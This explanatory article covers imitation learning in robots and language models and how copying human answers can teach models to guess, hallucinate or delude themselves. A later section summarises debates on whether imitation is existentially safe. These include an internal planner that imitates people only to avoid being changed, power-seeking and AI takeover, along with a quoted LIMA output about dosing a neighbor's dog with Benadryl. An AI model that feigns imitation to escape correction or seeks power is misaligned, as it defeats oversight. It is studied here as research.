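# When human-written demonstrations teach language models the wrong lessons

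## Learning by copying, in robots and in language models

Learning from demonstration, or imitation learning, is a family of methods for teaching a machine a skill from examples of someone else performing it. Roboticists have used it to teach robots to assemble parts, swing tennis rackets and drum. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, use it when they have people write good answers to a set of questions and train a model to reproduce those answers.

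Copying works best when the person and the machine are alike, and they rarely are. Someone who writes an answer has knowledge and skills that the model lacks, has a body and a past, and writes with other human readers in mind. Where such a difference matters, a model can copy a good answer faithfully and still give a bad one. Robotics researchers met this problem early, because a robot arm differs so plainly from a human one, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from their field.

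### Behavior cloning

A demonstration is an example of the wanted behavior. The demonstrator produces it, and the learner is the system trained on it. The learner acquires a policy, which *Recent Advances in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Ravichandar, Polydoros and colleagues, 2020) defines as a function from the available information to an action. A robot's policy might turn camera images and joint angles into motor commands. According to the review, demonstrations are useful when a behavior is too hard to script or to express as a quantity to maximize, but a person can simply show it. Answering arbitrary questions helpfully fits this description well.

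The plainest way to get a policy out of demonstrations is behavior cloning, which means training the learner to assign high probability to the actions that the demonstrator took. Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2002), in *Imitation With ALICE*, describe an early case. Researchers modified a flight simulator so that it logged what people did at the controls, fed the logs to a learning program, and derived autopilot code from the decision tree that came out. Current systems use a neural network instead of a decision tree. Its policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ gives a probability to each action $a$ in a situation, or state, $s$, and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which *LM-GRASP* (2026) defines as an average over the demonstration data. For $N$ recorded pairs of a state $s_i$ and an action $a_i$ it comes to:

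$$L_{\text{cloning}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

The loss is the average, over the recorded pairs, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the recorded action. It is zero when the learner gave every recorded action a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as the probability of any one of them approaches zero.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of a language model is the same procedure with pieces of text as the actions. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and at each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The state is the prompt $x$ plus the answer so far, and the action is the next token. The probability of a whole answer is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its negative logarithm is a sum, as *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for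 Quantum Field Theory* (2026) derives in a few lines:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ in the human's answer and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) states formally that next-token prediction is behavior cloning with a logarithmic loss, in an environment where each step only adds the chosen token to the end of the text.

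Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, the human wrote "It is Canberra", and each word is one token. If the model gave "It" a probability of 0.5, "is" 0.9 and "Canberra" 0.2, the whole answer had a probability of 0.09, and the loss is 0.69 + 0.11 + 1.61 = 2.41. Two thirds of that comes from "Canberra", the only word that states the fact. A training step then raises the probability of the tokens the human wrote. The gradient given in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) pushes every other token down in proportion to the probability the model had given it. So a model with a 30% chance of opening with "The", on its way to "The capital is Canberra", gets exactly the same correction on that word as a model with a 30% chance of opening with "Sydney", even though the first answer is right and the second is wrong.

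During training, a language model always predicts the next token from human-written text, but in use it continues its own text, so early mistakes may compound.

Developers build an assistant in stages. Pretraining on a huge body of general text yields a base model, which continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Next comes supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers. Only the data change, and *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) even calls SFT "no different from pre-training". In the feedback stage that follows, people compare candidate answers and the model shifts toward the kind they prefer, or a program checks the answers to problems where that is possible. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, credit training on checkable answers with most of the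 reasoning ability of current models. Preference training replaces the goal of copying with a different target, which *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) describes as a starting model tilted toward the responses that people prefer. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the fine-tuned model still supplies the first answers for people to judge, and that the later training usually penalizes the new model for moving far from it. The feedback stage therefore starts with whatever SFT got wrong.

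### The correspondence problem

Both losses above define the demonstrator's action as the right answer. This definition fails when a robot learns by watching a person, because their bodies differ. If the robot's arm and the person's arm have different numbers of joints, their movements can't be matched one to one, and someone has to decide what counts as doing the same thing.

In *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning* (2002), Nehaniv and Dautenhahn describe a demonstrator whose behavior leads from a starting state through a series of subgoals. The imitator, whose body may be very different, has to find actions that lead from a corresponding starting state through corresponding subgoals. They formalize this with two relations, one that pairs the demonstrator's states with the imitator's and one that pairs their sequences of actions. The relations form a correspondence if paired sequences,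 begun in paired states, always end in paired states. The imitator then looks for the behavior with the smallest dissimilarity to the demonstrator's, summed over the steps.

What the imitator has to copy depends on how one measures dissimilarity. If only the actions count, the result is mimicry. If only the states count, the imitator can use any actions that reach them, and if only the last state counts, it can also take any route there. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn leave the choice of measure to an observer, who may be the teacher, the learner or a third party, and they think this choice is largely subjective. They also note that exact copying is "almost never possible", even between similar bodies. Looser copying is often possible. For example, dolphins that imitate human trainers raise their tails when the trainers raise their legs.

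Alissandrakis and colleagues studied a small version of the problem using chess pieces. A queen moves around an otherwise empty board, and a bishop or a knight tries to copy its movements. A bishop moves only diagonally, so it always stays on squares of one color. When the queen moves one square forward, the bishop cannot do the same. Whether it should stop at a neighboring square or stay put depends on the measure used to judge the imitation.

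Argall, Chernova and colleagues (2009), in *A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration*, divided the problem into two mappings, which Geiger, Hofmann and Schölkopf (2016) restate in *Experimental and causal view on information integration in autonomous agents*. The record mapping runs from the demonstrator's experience to the data and concerns which aspects of the demonstration were measured and recorded. The embodiment mapping runs from the data to the learner and concerns whether the learner can carry out the recorded actions unchanged, with similar results, or whether someone must transform them first.

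Problems with the record mapping can be hard to spot because the data look complete. Chernova and Thomaz's *Robot Learning From Human Teachers* describes a teacher who steers a robot while looking at parts of the room that its forward-facing camera cannot see. The recording may then contain, for example, a swerve with no visible cause, and the robot may be unable to learn the task correctly. A few research groups fixed this by limiting the teacher's view to a screen showing the robot's camera output, so that every recorded decision was based on something the robot could also see.

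### What roboticists did about it

Much of the practical work changes how people give the demonstration. In teleoperation, the person drives the robot with a joystick or virtual-reality controller while the robot's sensors record. In kinesthetic teaching, the person moves the robot's arm through the task by hand. Both methods record movements that the robot can make, and Ravichandar and colleagues write that recording on the robot eliminates the correspondence problem.

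Guiding a robot by hand and teleoperating it are both awkward. Guiding by hand suits arms much better than legs or robotic hands, and Calinon (2019) adds that the user is no longer performing the task and can control only a few joints at once. Teleoperation needs an interface and some practice. It also separates the operator from the object, so the replayed motion can press too hard and damage something fragile, according to *SEED-UMI* (2026). In that paper's system, the human and the robot use the same exoskeleton, so their motions correspond and the person still feels the contact.

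The alternative, which roboticists call retargeting, is to let people use their own hands and translate the motion afterward. People find this the easiest way to demonstrate, but it is also the hardest to build software for. In *One-Shot Imitation under Mismatched Execution*, Kedia, Dan and colleagues found that matching human and robot video frame by frame fails because people move faster and use both hands. Comparing whole sequences worked better. In *Hand2Robot*, Akash, Nag and colleagues (2026) built software that recognizes which of six grasps a person is using and works out where a two-jaw gripper should close instead. They had three adults demonstrate a task with a cube in several ways. Robots trained on the translated hand movements succeeded 86.7% of the time, against 45.6% and 12.2% for robots trained on the same people's demonstrations with two teleoperation devices. Three people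 and one cube are limited evidence, but the large gap suggests that forcing a demonstrator to act within the learner's limits can make the demonstration worse.

By late 2026 the field was investing heavily in human data. *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that the release, first-person video with hand and head tracking, is a tenth of the company's internal collection. *Can Robots Learn from Watching Us?* (Doriwala, Mannam and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment at the data company Scale that compared a policy trained on five hours of robot demonstrations with one trained on the same five hours plus five hours of human demonstrations. In unfamiliar scenes, adding the human data raised success from 20% to 40% on one task and from 30% to 45% on another, but in familiar scenes it lowered success by ten percentage points on both. The human examples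 seem to have helped the robot recognize the task and to have made its arm movements less precise. *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that using human video to help robots correct their own failed attempts raised success from 40% to 81% over seven tasks.

Moving a shared model to a new robot still takes further work. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) sorted 21 systems and groups of methods by the work that remains. All 21 left some, such as matching the model's outputs to the robot's controller or managing forces on contact, and none had safe stopping and recovery as its main focus.

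### The best copy can be the worst behavior

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that a learner that cannot match its demonstrator may not come close enough. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, he considers a "copycat" AI that predicts what its user would do and does that. This seems safe because the system would never do anything its user would not do, but problems arise as soon as it cannot copy the user exactly.

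A human is teaching a robot to stack blocks. In 95% of trials the human stacks them in about three seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it takes ten seconds. It can also knock the pile over much as the human does, but it should clearly stack the blocks slowly instead.

To find the best copy one needs a measure of closeness, and the common one is the KL divergence, written here as KL(P, Q) for two probability distributions P and Q:

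$$\mathrm{KL}(P, Q) = \sum_{i} P(i)\,\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Outcomes that P never produces add nothing to the sum. If P produces an outcome that Q never does, the sum is infinite. Swapping P and Q therefore changes the result, so trying both orders is worthwhile.

| | Stacks fast | Stacks slowly | Fails | KL(robot, human) |
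|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 95% | 0% | 5% | |
| Robot that always stacks slowly | 0% | 100% | 0% | infinite |
| Robot that always fails | 0% | 0% | 100% | log 20, about 3.0 |

When the robot's distribution comes first in the divergence, a robot that always fails has a divergence of 1 × log(1/0.05), which is log 20, or about 3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The human never stacks slowly, so any amount of slow stacking makes the divergence infinite, and always failing is the best copy by this measure.

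KL(human, robot), with the human's distribution first, is infinite whatever the robot does, because the human usually stacks fast and the robot never can. Behavior cloning minimizes the average of −log π over a demonstrator's actions, which is the same as minimizing this divergence, since the two differ only by a term that the learner cannot affect. But a neural network never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, so suppose it keeps 0.1% on fast stacking. Moving some of the remaining 99.9% from slow stacking to failure lowers the divergence, because 5% of the demonstrations are failures and none show slow stacking. The divergence is 6.36 for a robot that puts the whole remainder on failure and 6.59 for one that fails only 1% of the time and otherwise stacks slowly, so maximum likelihood also favors the robot that knocks the pile over.

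The result would change little if the human occasionally stacked slowly. If the human stacked slowly in 1% of trials, stacked fast in 94% and failed in the other 5%, a robot that can't stack fast would still fail five times out of six. The best copy under KL(robot, human) keeps the human's proportions among the remaining outcomes, which are one slow success to five failures, and maximum likelihood gives the same ratio. When a learner cannot reproduce the best part of a demonstrator's behavior, imitation leads it to do more of whatever else the demonstrator did, good or bad.

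Describing the outcomes differently would change the answer. If "stacked" were a single outcome regardless of speed, the robot could match the human perfectly, 95% to 5%. This is Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's point about measuring dissimilarity, and it means someone has to know beforehand that success matters and speed does not. Christiano concluded that a copycat can't be guaranteed never to do anything its user would not do, and that such a guarantee is not even desirable, because the right behavior here is one that the human never shows.

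### Four mismatches in text

A robot may be physically unable to reproduce a person's movements, whereas a language model can write any sentence that a person can. But the model may not be able to choose that sentence the way the person did. Roughly four kinds of difference between human writers and models make copying go wrong.

Some differences between human demonstrators and language models are in their bodies and circumstances. A person can truthfully write "I have made this soup for years" or offer to check something and call back tomorrow, but the same words are false coming from a model with no kitchen or telephone.

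Others concern what the writer knew. The writer of an answer may have known the fact or looked it up, but the training data contain only the answer, much as the robot's recording contained the swerve but not what the teacher saw. In his essay, Christiano treats such extra human inputs as a minor problem because the learner can always predict from the information it has. Critics of SFT reply that training a model to predict facts it doesn't know teaches it to guess.

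Demonstrators can be more or less skilled than the model they teach. Mendes and colleagues describe expert solutions to mathematics problems that leave out steps a human reader can fill in but the model needs. They report that training directly on such solutions makes a model's reasoning much worse. Ravichandar and colleagues note that a learner trained only on demonstrations is also limited to its teacher's abilities. This limit matters more as models come to surpass the people who write their demonstrations.

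The last kind is manner of writing. People usually solve a problem first and write it up afterward, often putting the conclusion before the steps that support it. Reasoning models explore as they write, and *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) identifies this as a key difference in style between model and human solutions. A polished human proof leaves out the false starts and corrections, and a model that works a problem out by writing may need them.

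## The argument that copying teaches a model to guess

Copying a human-written answer can teach a model to make things up when the writer knew something that the model does not. The alignment researcher Leo Gao made this argument in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021). John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument at Berkeley in April 2023, in his talk *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Yoav Goldberg retold and extended Schulman's argument that month in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. All three wanted to explain hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce fluent statements that are false.

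### What a perfect copy does

Suppose the person writing an answer relies on a fact $z$ that does not appear in the prompt $x$. The model has to predict the answer from $x$ alone. The policy with the lowest behavior-cloning loss is then:

$$\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{human}}(a \mid x, z)$$

Here $p(z \mid x)$ is the probability of each possible value of the fact, given only the prompt, and $\pi_{\text{human}}(a \mid x, z)$ is the probability that the person gives answer $a$ when the fact is $z$. The loss is lowest when the learner's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. For any one prompt, those frequencies are the person's behavior averaged over the possible values of $z$. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* for a learner that can represent any policy based on what it sees, and call the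 result policy averaging.

Gao points out that when a model samples from this average, it is in effect guessing a value of $z$ at random, according to its probability, and then writing like someone who had observed that value.

For example, suppose that annotators, the people hired to write answers, answer 90% of questions of a certain kind correctly and without hedging, and reply "I don't know" to the other 10%. On one such question, the model gives four possible answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. These probabilities are calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of 0.4 are right 40% of the time. A model that copies the annotators perfectly answers without hedging 90% of the time and chooses among the four answers in those proportions. It chooses the first answer with probability 0.4, and that answer is right with probability 0.4. The same reasoning applies to the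 other three, so an unhedged answer is right with probability 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30. Overall, 27% of the model's replies are right, 10% are "I don't know" and 63% are confident errors.

Always choosing the most probable reply helps only a little. That reply is the first answer, at 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%, compared with 10% for "I don't know". The model would then be wrong 60% of the time and would never answer "I don't know".

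A more honest model would do worse in training. If it said "I don't know" 90% of the time and otherwise guessed in the same proportions, its average loss would be 3.23, compared with 1.48 for the perfect copy (counting each reply as a single action). The perfect copy's probabilities are still calibrated, but the user sees only one reply, phrased as if someone had looked it up.

Copying also teaches a model to guess instead of finding out what it doesn't know. Gao notes that people rarely need to ask about things they know from common sense, so a model that copies them learns to ask just as rarely, even though it has less common sense. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* makes the same point about exploration, since an expert who already has the information never demonstrates how to look for it.

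Weihs and colleagues built a game around this problem. In a version with four doors, one door gives 1 point to anyone who enters a fixed code, which a player can learn by trial and error. Of the other three doors, one gives 2 points and two lose the player 2 points each, and their positions change from game to game. The expert knows which door gives 2 points and goes straight to it, so no demonstration shows anyone entering the code. A player that copies the expert opens one of those three doors at random and loses two thirds of a point on average, when it could have learned the code and earned 1 point every time.

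### Knowing more, or calculating worse

Copying can also waste what a model knows. Gao argues that if the model knows more than the person, a faithful copy will gather information it doesn't need, discard it, and decide as poorly as the person. In the example above, a model that was certain of the answer would still say "I don't know" 10% of the time. Gao considers this less dangerous than false confidence, though it wastes effort and may lead people to underestimate the model.

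Copying can fail even when the person and the model have the same information. Gao imagines a task in which each can do a sum unaided or accept a small penalty for using a calculator. A person who is good at mental arithmetic seldom uses the calculator. A model that is worse at arithmetic and copies this habit will get sums wrong, while a model that is better than the person it copies will take the penalty for a calculator it doesn't need. Adding information to the prompt would not help, because nothing is missing from it.

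### Unknown facts in the training data

In Schulman's version, according to The Decoder's report of the talk, the facts a model has stored before fine-tuning form a kind of graph inside the network, and fine-tuning teaches it a function that reads from this graph. If the model already stores the fact that *Star Wars* is science fiction, a training question about the film's genre teaches it to report what it has stored. But if it has never come across the title of the Han Solo spin-off, a training example with the correct answer, *Solo*, teaches it to answer without knowing. Wrong answers in the data can instead teach it to withhold facts it has.

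According to Goldberg, a model can respond in two ways when a demonstration contains a fact it doesn't know. It may memorize that one question and its answer, which does little harm or good. Or it may generalize, as developers want it to, and learn to make things up. Goldberg limits the argument to questions that the model must answer from memory. It doesn't apply to summarizing or translating, where the prompt contains the text the model needs, or to writing stories, where the model is supposed to invent.

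The argument also applies when the demonstrator is another model. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more, because they store fewer facts than ChatGPT. Goldberg adds that they may copy ChatGPT's refusals on questions they could have answered.

Unlike Schulman's argument, Gao's applies to any training on human text, including pretraining. He cites hallucination in GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were base models, as an example. On this view, SFT continues a problem that already exists. Schulman makes the stronger claim that a modest number of unfamiliar facts in the fine-tuning data can change how a model treats other questions. Researchers can test this by fine-tuning models on facts they don't know.

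In the comments on Goldberg's post, one reader argued that fine-tuning a whole network changes its stored facts as well as its behavior, just as pretraining does, so the model might simply learn about *Solo*. Another replied that a model taught the populations of some countries still doesn't know the rest, and has now practiced supplying such numbers. A third pointed out that in OpenAI's InstructGPT results, the SFT models hallucinated less than the models further trained with reinforcement learning, the opposite of what the argument suggests. Another commenter said this was true only of the largest model.

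### When a model takes its own guess as evidence

Because a language model continues its own text, a guess also affects what it writes next. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show in *Shaking the foundations* how this can turn a guess into false certainty, which they call self-delusion.

Their smallest example has two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows the arrangement always opens the box with the prize. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't include what the expert knew beforehand.

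The model then plays by itself. With no information about where the prize is, it correctly gives each box a probability of one half, and it happens to pick box 1. In every record where someone opened box 1, the prize was there. If the model treats its own choice like the choices in the records, it now gives box 1 a probability of one, although the real chance is still one half. If it had picked box 2, it would have made the same mistake about that box.

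The mistake is to condition on the choice, that is, to treat it as evidence about the arrangement. The expert's choice was evidence, because the arrangement caused it. The model's own choice is an intervention, something the model brought about without knowing the arrangement, and so it carries no information about it. Causal theory writes an intervention as $do(a)$. If $\theta$ is the hidden arrangement, $a$ the action and $o$ the observed result, the two ways of updating are:

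$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

They differ only in the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$, the probability that an expert who knew $\theta$ would have chosen $a$. A model that leaves out this factor learns from the results of its actions and not from the actions themselves.

The extra factor can outweigh the evidence. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. That result should divide the odds that arm 3 is the best arm, against any other arm, by three. But an expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 when it is the best arm, so a model that conditions on its own pull also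 multiplies the odds by six, and they double despite the failure.

In one of the three runs shown, such a model never tried the best arm. It pulled one wrong arm 19 times and another once, although only five of its 20 pulls earned a reward. In the second run, the model also ended up mostly pulling a wrong arm, and in the third it found the best one. In all three runs where the model treated its pulls as interventions, it explored more and ended up mostly pulling the best arm.

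*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has not learned who wrote a research paper and happens to output "Maxwell". The model then predicts how a text naming Maxwell as the author would continue. People who name a paper's author in writing usually know who wrote it, so the model goes on to add details about Maxwell.

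*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) recorded this kind of behavior in GPT-4. Asked whether 9677 is prime, the model said no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. When asked separately, it recognized that 13 is not a factor. The paper suggests that models make such claims to stay consistent with what they have already written, not because they lack the knowledge. This fits the theory, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that models habitually defend whatever answer they give first.

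### When copying is safe

The delusion does not arise if the model can see everything the expert's choice depended on. If it can see where the prize is, its own choice adds no information, so conditioning and intervening give the same result. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small in many practical settings because the observations reveal most of what matters. It should be largest when the prompt is ambiguous and the model has no way to find out more.

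Feedback may also correct the model over time. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) varied the reliability of the expert and of the feedback in a similar five-armed game and compared two kinds of imitator after 2,000 steps. An off-policy imitator, which learns only from the expert's recorded play, matched the expert in some settings. In others it repeated its first random choice indefinitely and was right a fifth of the time, and a slight change in the settings could switch the result from one to the other. An on-policy imitator, which learns from its own play, matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. Off-policy copying worked in more settings when the expert made more mistakes, as the arithmetic above would suggest, since a careless expert's choices are weaker evidence of which arm is best.

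To leave out the misleading factor, a model would also have to distinguish its own words from other people's. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found some ability to do this in assistants but not in base models. They had language models read their own answers and those of other models, and measured how uncertain each model was about the next token. All five assistants they compared were less uncertain when reading their own text. In one model family where they could test each training stage, the difference first appeared after SFT, which is surprising because SFT uses text the model didn't write. But a model that recognizes its own words may still treat them as evidence. Its greater confidence after its own text could mean that it is following a plan, or that it is deluding itself in the way Ortega and colleagues describe.

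### Training on the model's own attempts

Ortega and colleagues proposed a remedy that keeps the expert available during training. The model chooses an action, and the expert then reveals what it would have done in that position. The model learns from the expert's choice, but the game continues from the model's action. Recorded demonstrations can't supply this feedback, because once the model departs from a recording, the recording no longer shows what would have happened. More data and a larger model don't remove the bias, because it comes from information missing from the recordings.

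Douglas and colleagues argue that the model does not need the expert if it trains on its own attempts and their results. In the box game, a model that plays by itself finds a frog half the time. In records of those games, opening box 1 leads to a prize only half the time, so a model trained on them predicts correctly even if it conditions on its choice.

They tested this with a simulated padlock that has 15 switches. The code for ten of the switches never changed, and the code for the other five was random in each game. The demonstrators knew the whole code, so the model learned that the lock opens once someone has set the last switches. The researchers measured the model's delusion as the KL divergence between its predictions that the lock would open and the truth. Further training on the model's own games, with failures labeled as failures, made its predictions more realistic and lowered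 the divergence from 1.39 to 0.18. The rate at which it found the code rose only slightly, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

Douglas and colleagues also describe a second kind of confusion, which concerns the demonstrator's competence rather than knowledge. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, and opening with a heart wins half the time whatever follows. The demonstrators choose at random, so an opening diamond leads to a win only a quarter of the time. A model trained on their games and asked to play like a winner opens with a heart two thirds of the time, because two thirds of the winners did. If it opened with a diamond, it would play the remaining diamonds correctly, but it in effect chooses its opening as if a random player were going to take over.

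Retraining the model on the games it won corrects this too. The odds of opening with a diamond start at 1 to 2 and double with each round of retraining, because the model now always wins after a diamond but only half the time after a heart. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this retraining leads to the best policy in any finite game of the type they study. In tic-tac-toe, two rounds raised a small model's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first against a random opponent. A win counted as 1 and a draw as half.

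These are toy games, and results from larger models are more mixed. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested Gemma 2 models on simple decision tasks and found that they tended to repeat whatever action had been most frequent so far. Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning cut the share of such choices from 70% to 35% when the action had appeared up to ten times. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained models on slot-machine games, some by SFT on expert play and some by reinforcement learning. Both groups did about as well as standard algorithms, and models that copied one algorithm outperformed it. But both groups were more likely than models without this training to stop exploring too soon and fail badly. Reinforcement learning seems to reduce a model's tendency to settle on an early guess, but it does not reliably remove it.

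### Could better demonstrations fix it?

The argument holds even if the model imitates imperfectly. Policy averaging describes what training pulls the model toward, and a model that falls short of that target can still pick up the confident tone. It may also make other kinds of errors, since *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that the usual training objectives lead to errors even when the data contain none.

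The argument holds only if the writer's confidence depends on something the model can't see. If annotators hesitate mostly over obscure questions, a model can learn to do the same, and those will often be the questions it can't answer. The 63% error rate in the example depends on the question offering no such clue. In practice there will often be some clue, so the harm should usually be smaller.

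Putting everything the annotator knew into the prompt would close the knowledge gap, though not the gap in arithmetic. Gao thinks this is impractical because people leave so much unsaid. It also fails without warning, because if the prompt omits something, the model will "silently roll the dice and then pretend nothing ever happened". Roboticists could restrict a teacher to the robot's camera view, but annotators can't forget what they know.

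Demonstrations of "I don't know" are easier to supply, and Schulman recommended including them. The Decoder reports that he thought they would teach a model how to express uncertainty but not when to. Suppose the annotators in the example said "I don't know" half the time instead of 10% of the time. Confident errors would fall from 63% to 35% of the replies, but right answers would fall from 27% to 15%, and the model would also refuse half of the similar questions whose answers it knew. Annotators can't limit the refusals to questions the model can't answer, because they don't know what it knows. Goldberg notes that they can teach it to refuse a whole category, such as questions about people, but this is a poor substitute.

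Schulman believed that models can often tell whether they know the answer to a simple question, so the missing information may already be in the model. He and Goldberg both turned to reinforcement learning to use it, since a model that loses points for wrong answers can learn to hold back when it is unsure. But Goldberg warns that if a model never says "I don't know", there are no such answers to reward, so it may first need some human examples of the phrase.

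## The case for training on human answers as they are

Schulman and Goldberg recommended reinforcement learning as the remedy, but it rewards a model for high scores, which the model can earn in ways nobody intended. Imitation trains the model to copy what a person did, so there is no score to exploit. Some researchers defend it for this reason as the safer way to train a powerful system. Others think imitation is enough, because a base model already has the knowledge and skills and a few good human answers bring them out. Both groups have to explain how a model that copies people could do better than those people.

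### Safety in resemblance

Christiano's essay on Arbital uses the block-stacking example to criticize copying, but it also gives the argument for copying. If a copycat AI does only what its user would do, a user who would never scheme to take over the world can be confident that the copycat won't either. Christiano also thought an AI trained by copying might exceed a person's own skill, because the person could do the task with help from one AI and another AI could learn to copy the two together.

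*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* applies this argument to human extinction. Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let humanity die out if they did. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person, and the better a system imitates people, the less likely it is to do this. Cohen and Hutter are much more worried about systems that plan over the long term, such as reinforcement learning agents, because developers train those to be as competent as possible rather than as human as possible.

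David Krueger warned in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) that because people plan, a system that predicts their decisions well has probably learned an imperfect version of their planning. For example, a person might plan only so far ahead, and the system might learn to plan without that limit. It could then pursue things that help with almost any goal, such as gaining resources. Krueger was unsure how serious this problem is. He noted that small errors in imitation may be harmless and that developers could choose models that can't learn to plan.

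Cohen and Hutter read Krueger as arguing that "do this optimally" is often a simpler idea than "do this as a human would", so a learner may settle on the simpler one. They reply that the training data are evidence against that idea, since even someone who agonizes for hours over the wording of a paper does not first take over the world to make sure of finishing it. A learner could assume that people act like people in most situations and like perfect optimizers in a few, but that theory is more complicated than the truth. If a small change would turn the wrong theory into the right one, training will probably make it.

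This argument works well against a system that predicts perfect optimization, but less well against Krueger's own example. A planner that looks ten years ahead and one that looks ahead forever might choose the same next word in almost every recorded situation, in which case their losses would be nearly equal.

A related worry is that a planner inside the model could have goals of its own and imitate people during training only to avoid being changed. Cohen and Hutter answer that some other part of the network would have to work out what a person would do, and during training the planner would only approve the result. Since that adds nothing to accuracy, training should gradually remove the planner. They are less sure of this reply than of their others because it depends on how the network is built.

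The argument assumes that the imitation is good, and it concerns human extinction, not everyday mistakes. A model with the lowest possible loss can still bluff when the writer knew something that the model doesn't. It then writes a sentence that a person might write, but in a situation where that person would not have written it. Current assistants are also not pure imitators, because developers train them further with feedback. The argument is a reason to do less of that training, but it gives no assurance about models that have already had it.

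### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how few demonstrations a model needs. Their superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMa base model on 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. Of the examples, 400 came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from a collection of language tasks. The researchers wrote the answers to the other 200 themselves.

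Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems as they stood in April 2023. They preferred LIMA's answer or called it a tie 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also did better than the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

The choice of examples mattered more than their number. In tests on a smaller model, training on up to 16 times as much data brought no improvement, while filtering the answers for quality and style raised the average score by half a point on a six-point scale. The full-size model, trained only on single exchanges, failed in 15 of 42 conversation turns. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 sample conversations to its training data, it failed in one of 46. Since so few examples were enough, the model probably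 already had the ability to hold a conversation.

LIMA is weaker evidence for using human answers as written, because Zhou and colleagues discarded first-person Stack Exchange answers and changed the usual "This article" at the start of wikiHow pages to "The following answer". This removed some statements that would be false coming from a model, but the trained model still made such statements. When asked in a test what to slip into the food of a neighbor's barking dog, it answered, "I have used Benadryl (diphenhydramine) to quiet dogs before", then explained the dose.

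Matching human text more closely did not make the answers better, either. As training went on, LIMA got worse at predicting Stack Exchange answers it had not seen, yet ChatGPT gave higher grades to LIMA's own answers. Zhou and colleagues chose when to stop training by reading the answers themselves.

Critics of the hypothesis, including Nathan Lambert in 2025, pointed out that performance on many tasks keeps improving through extensive fine-tuning. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) traces part of this dispute to vague terms such as "knowledge" and proposes measuring the length of the program that someone must add to a model to reach a given level of performance. A short program is enough if the ability is already in the model and easy to reach. In tests on two small open models, SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B, versions from later stages of training needed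 much shorter programs than the pretrained versions to perform equally well.

On this measure, pretraining supplies much of the ability and later training makes it easier to use, which agrees with the first half of the hypothesis. But making an ability easy to use may itself take a lot of training, so 1,000 examples may not always be enough. The hypothesis also doesn't weaken the argument about guessing, because if SFT mainly teaches a manner of answering, it can teach a model to answer confidently even when it lacks the relevant information.

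### Faults of the alternatives

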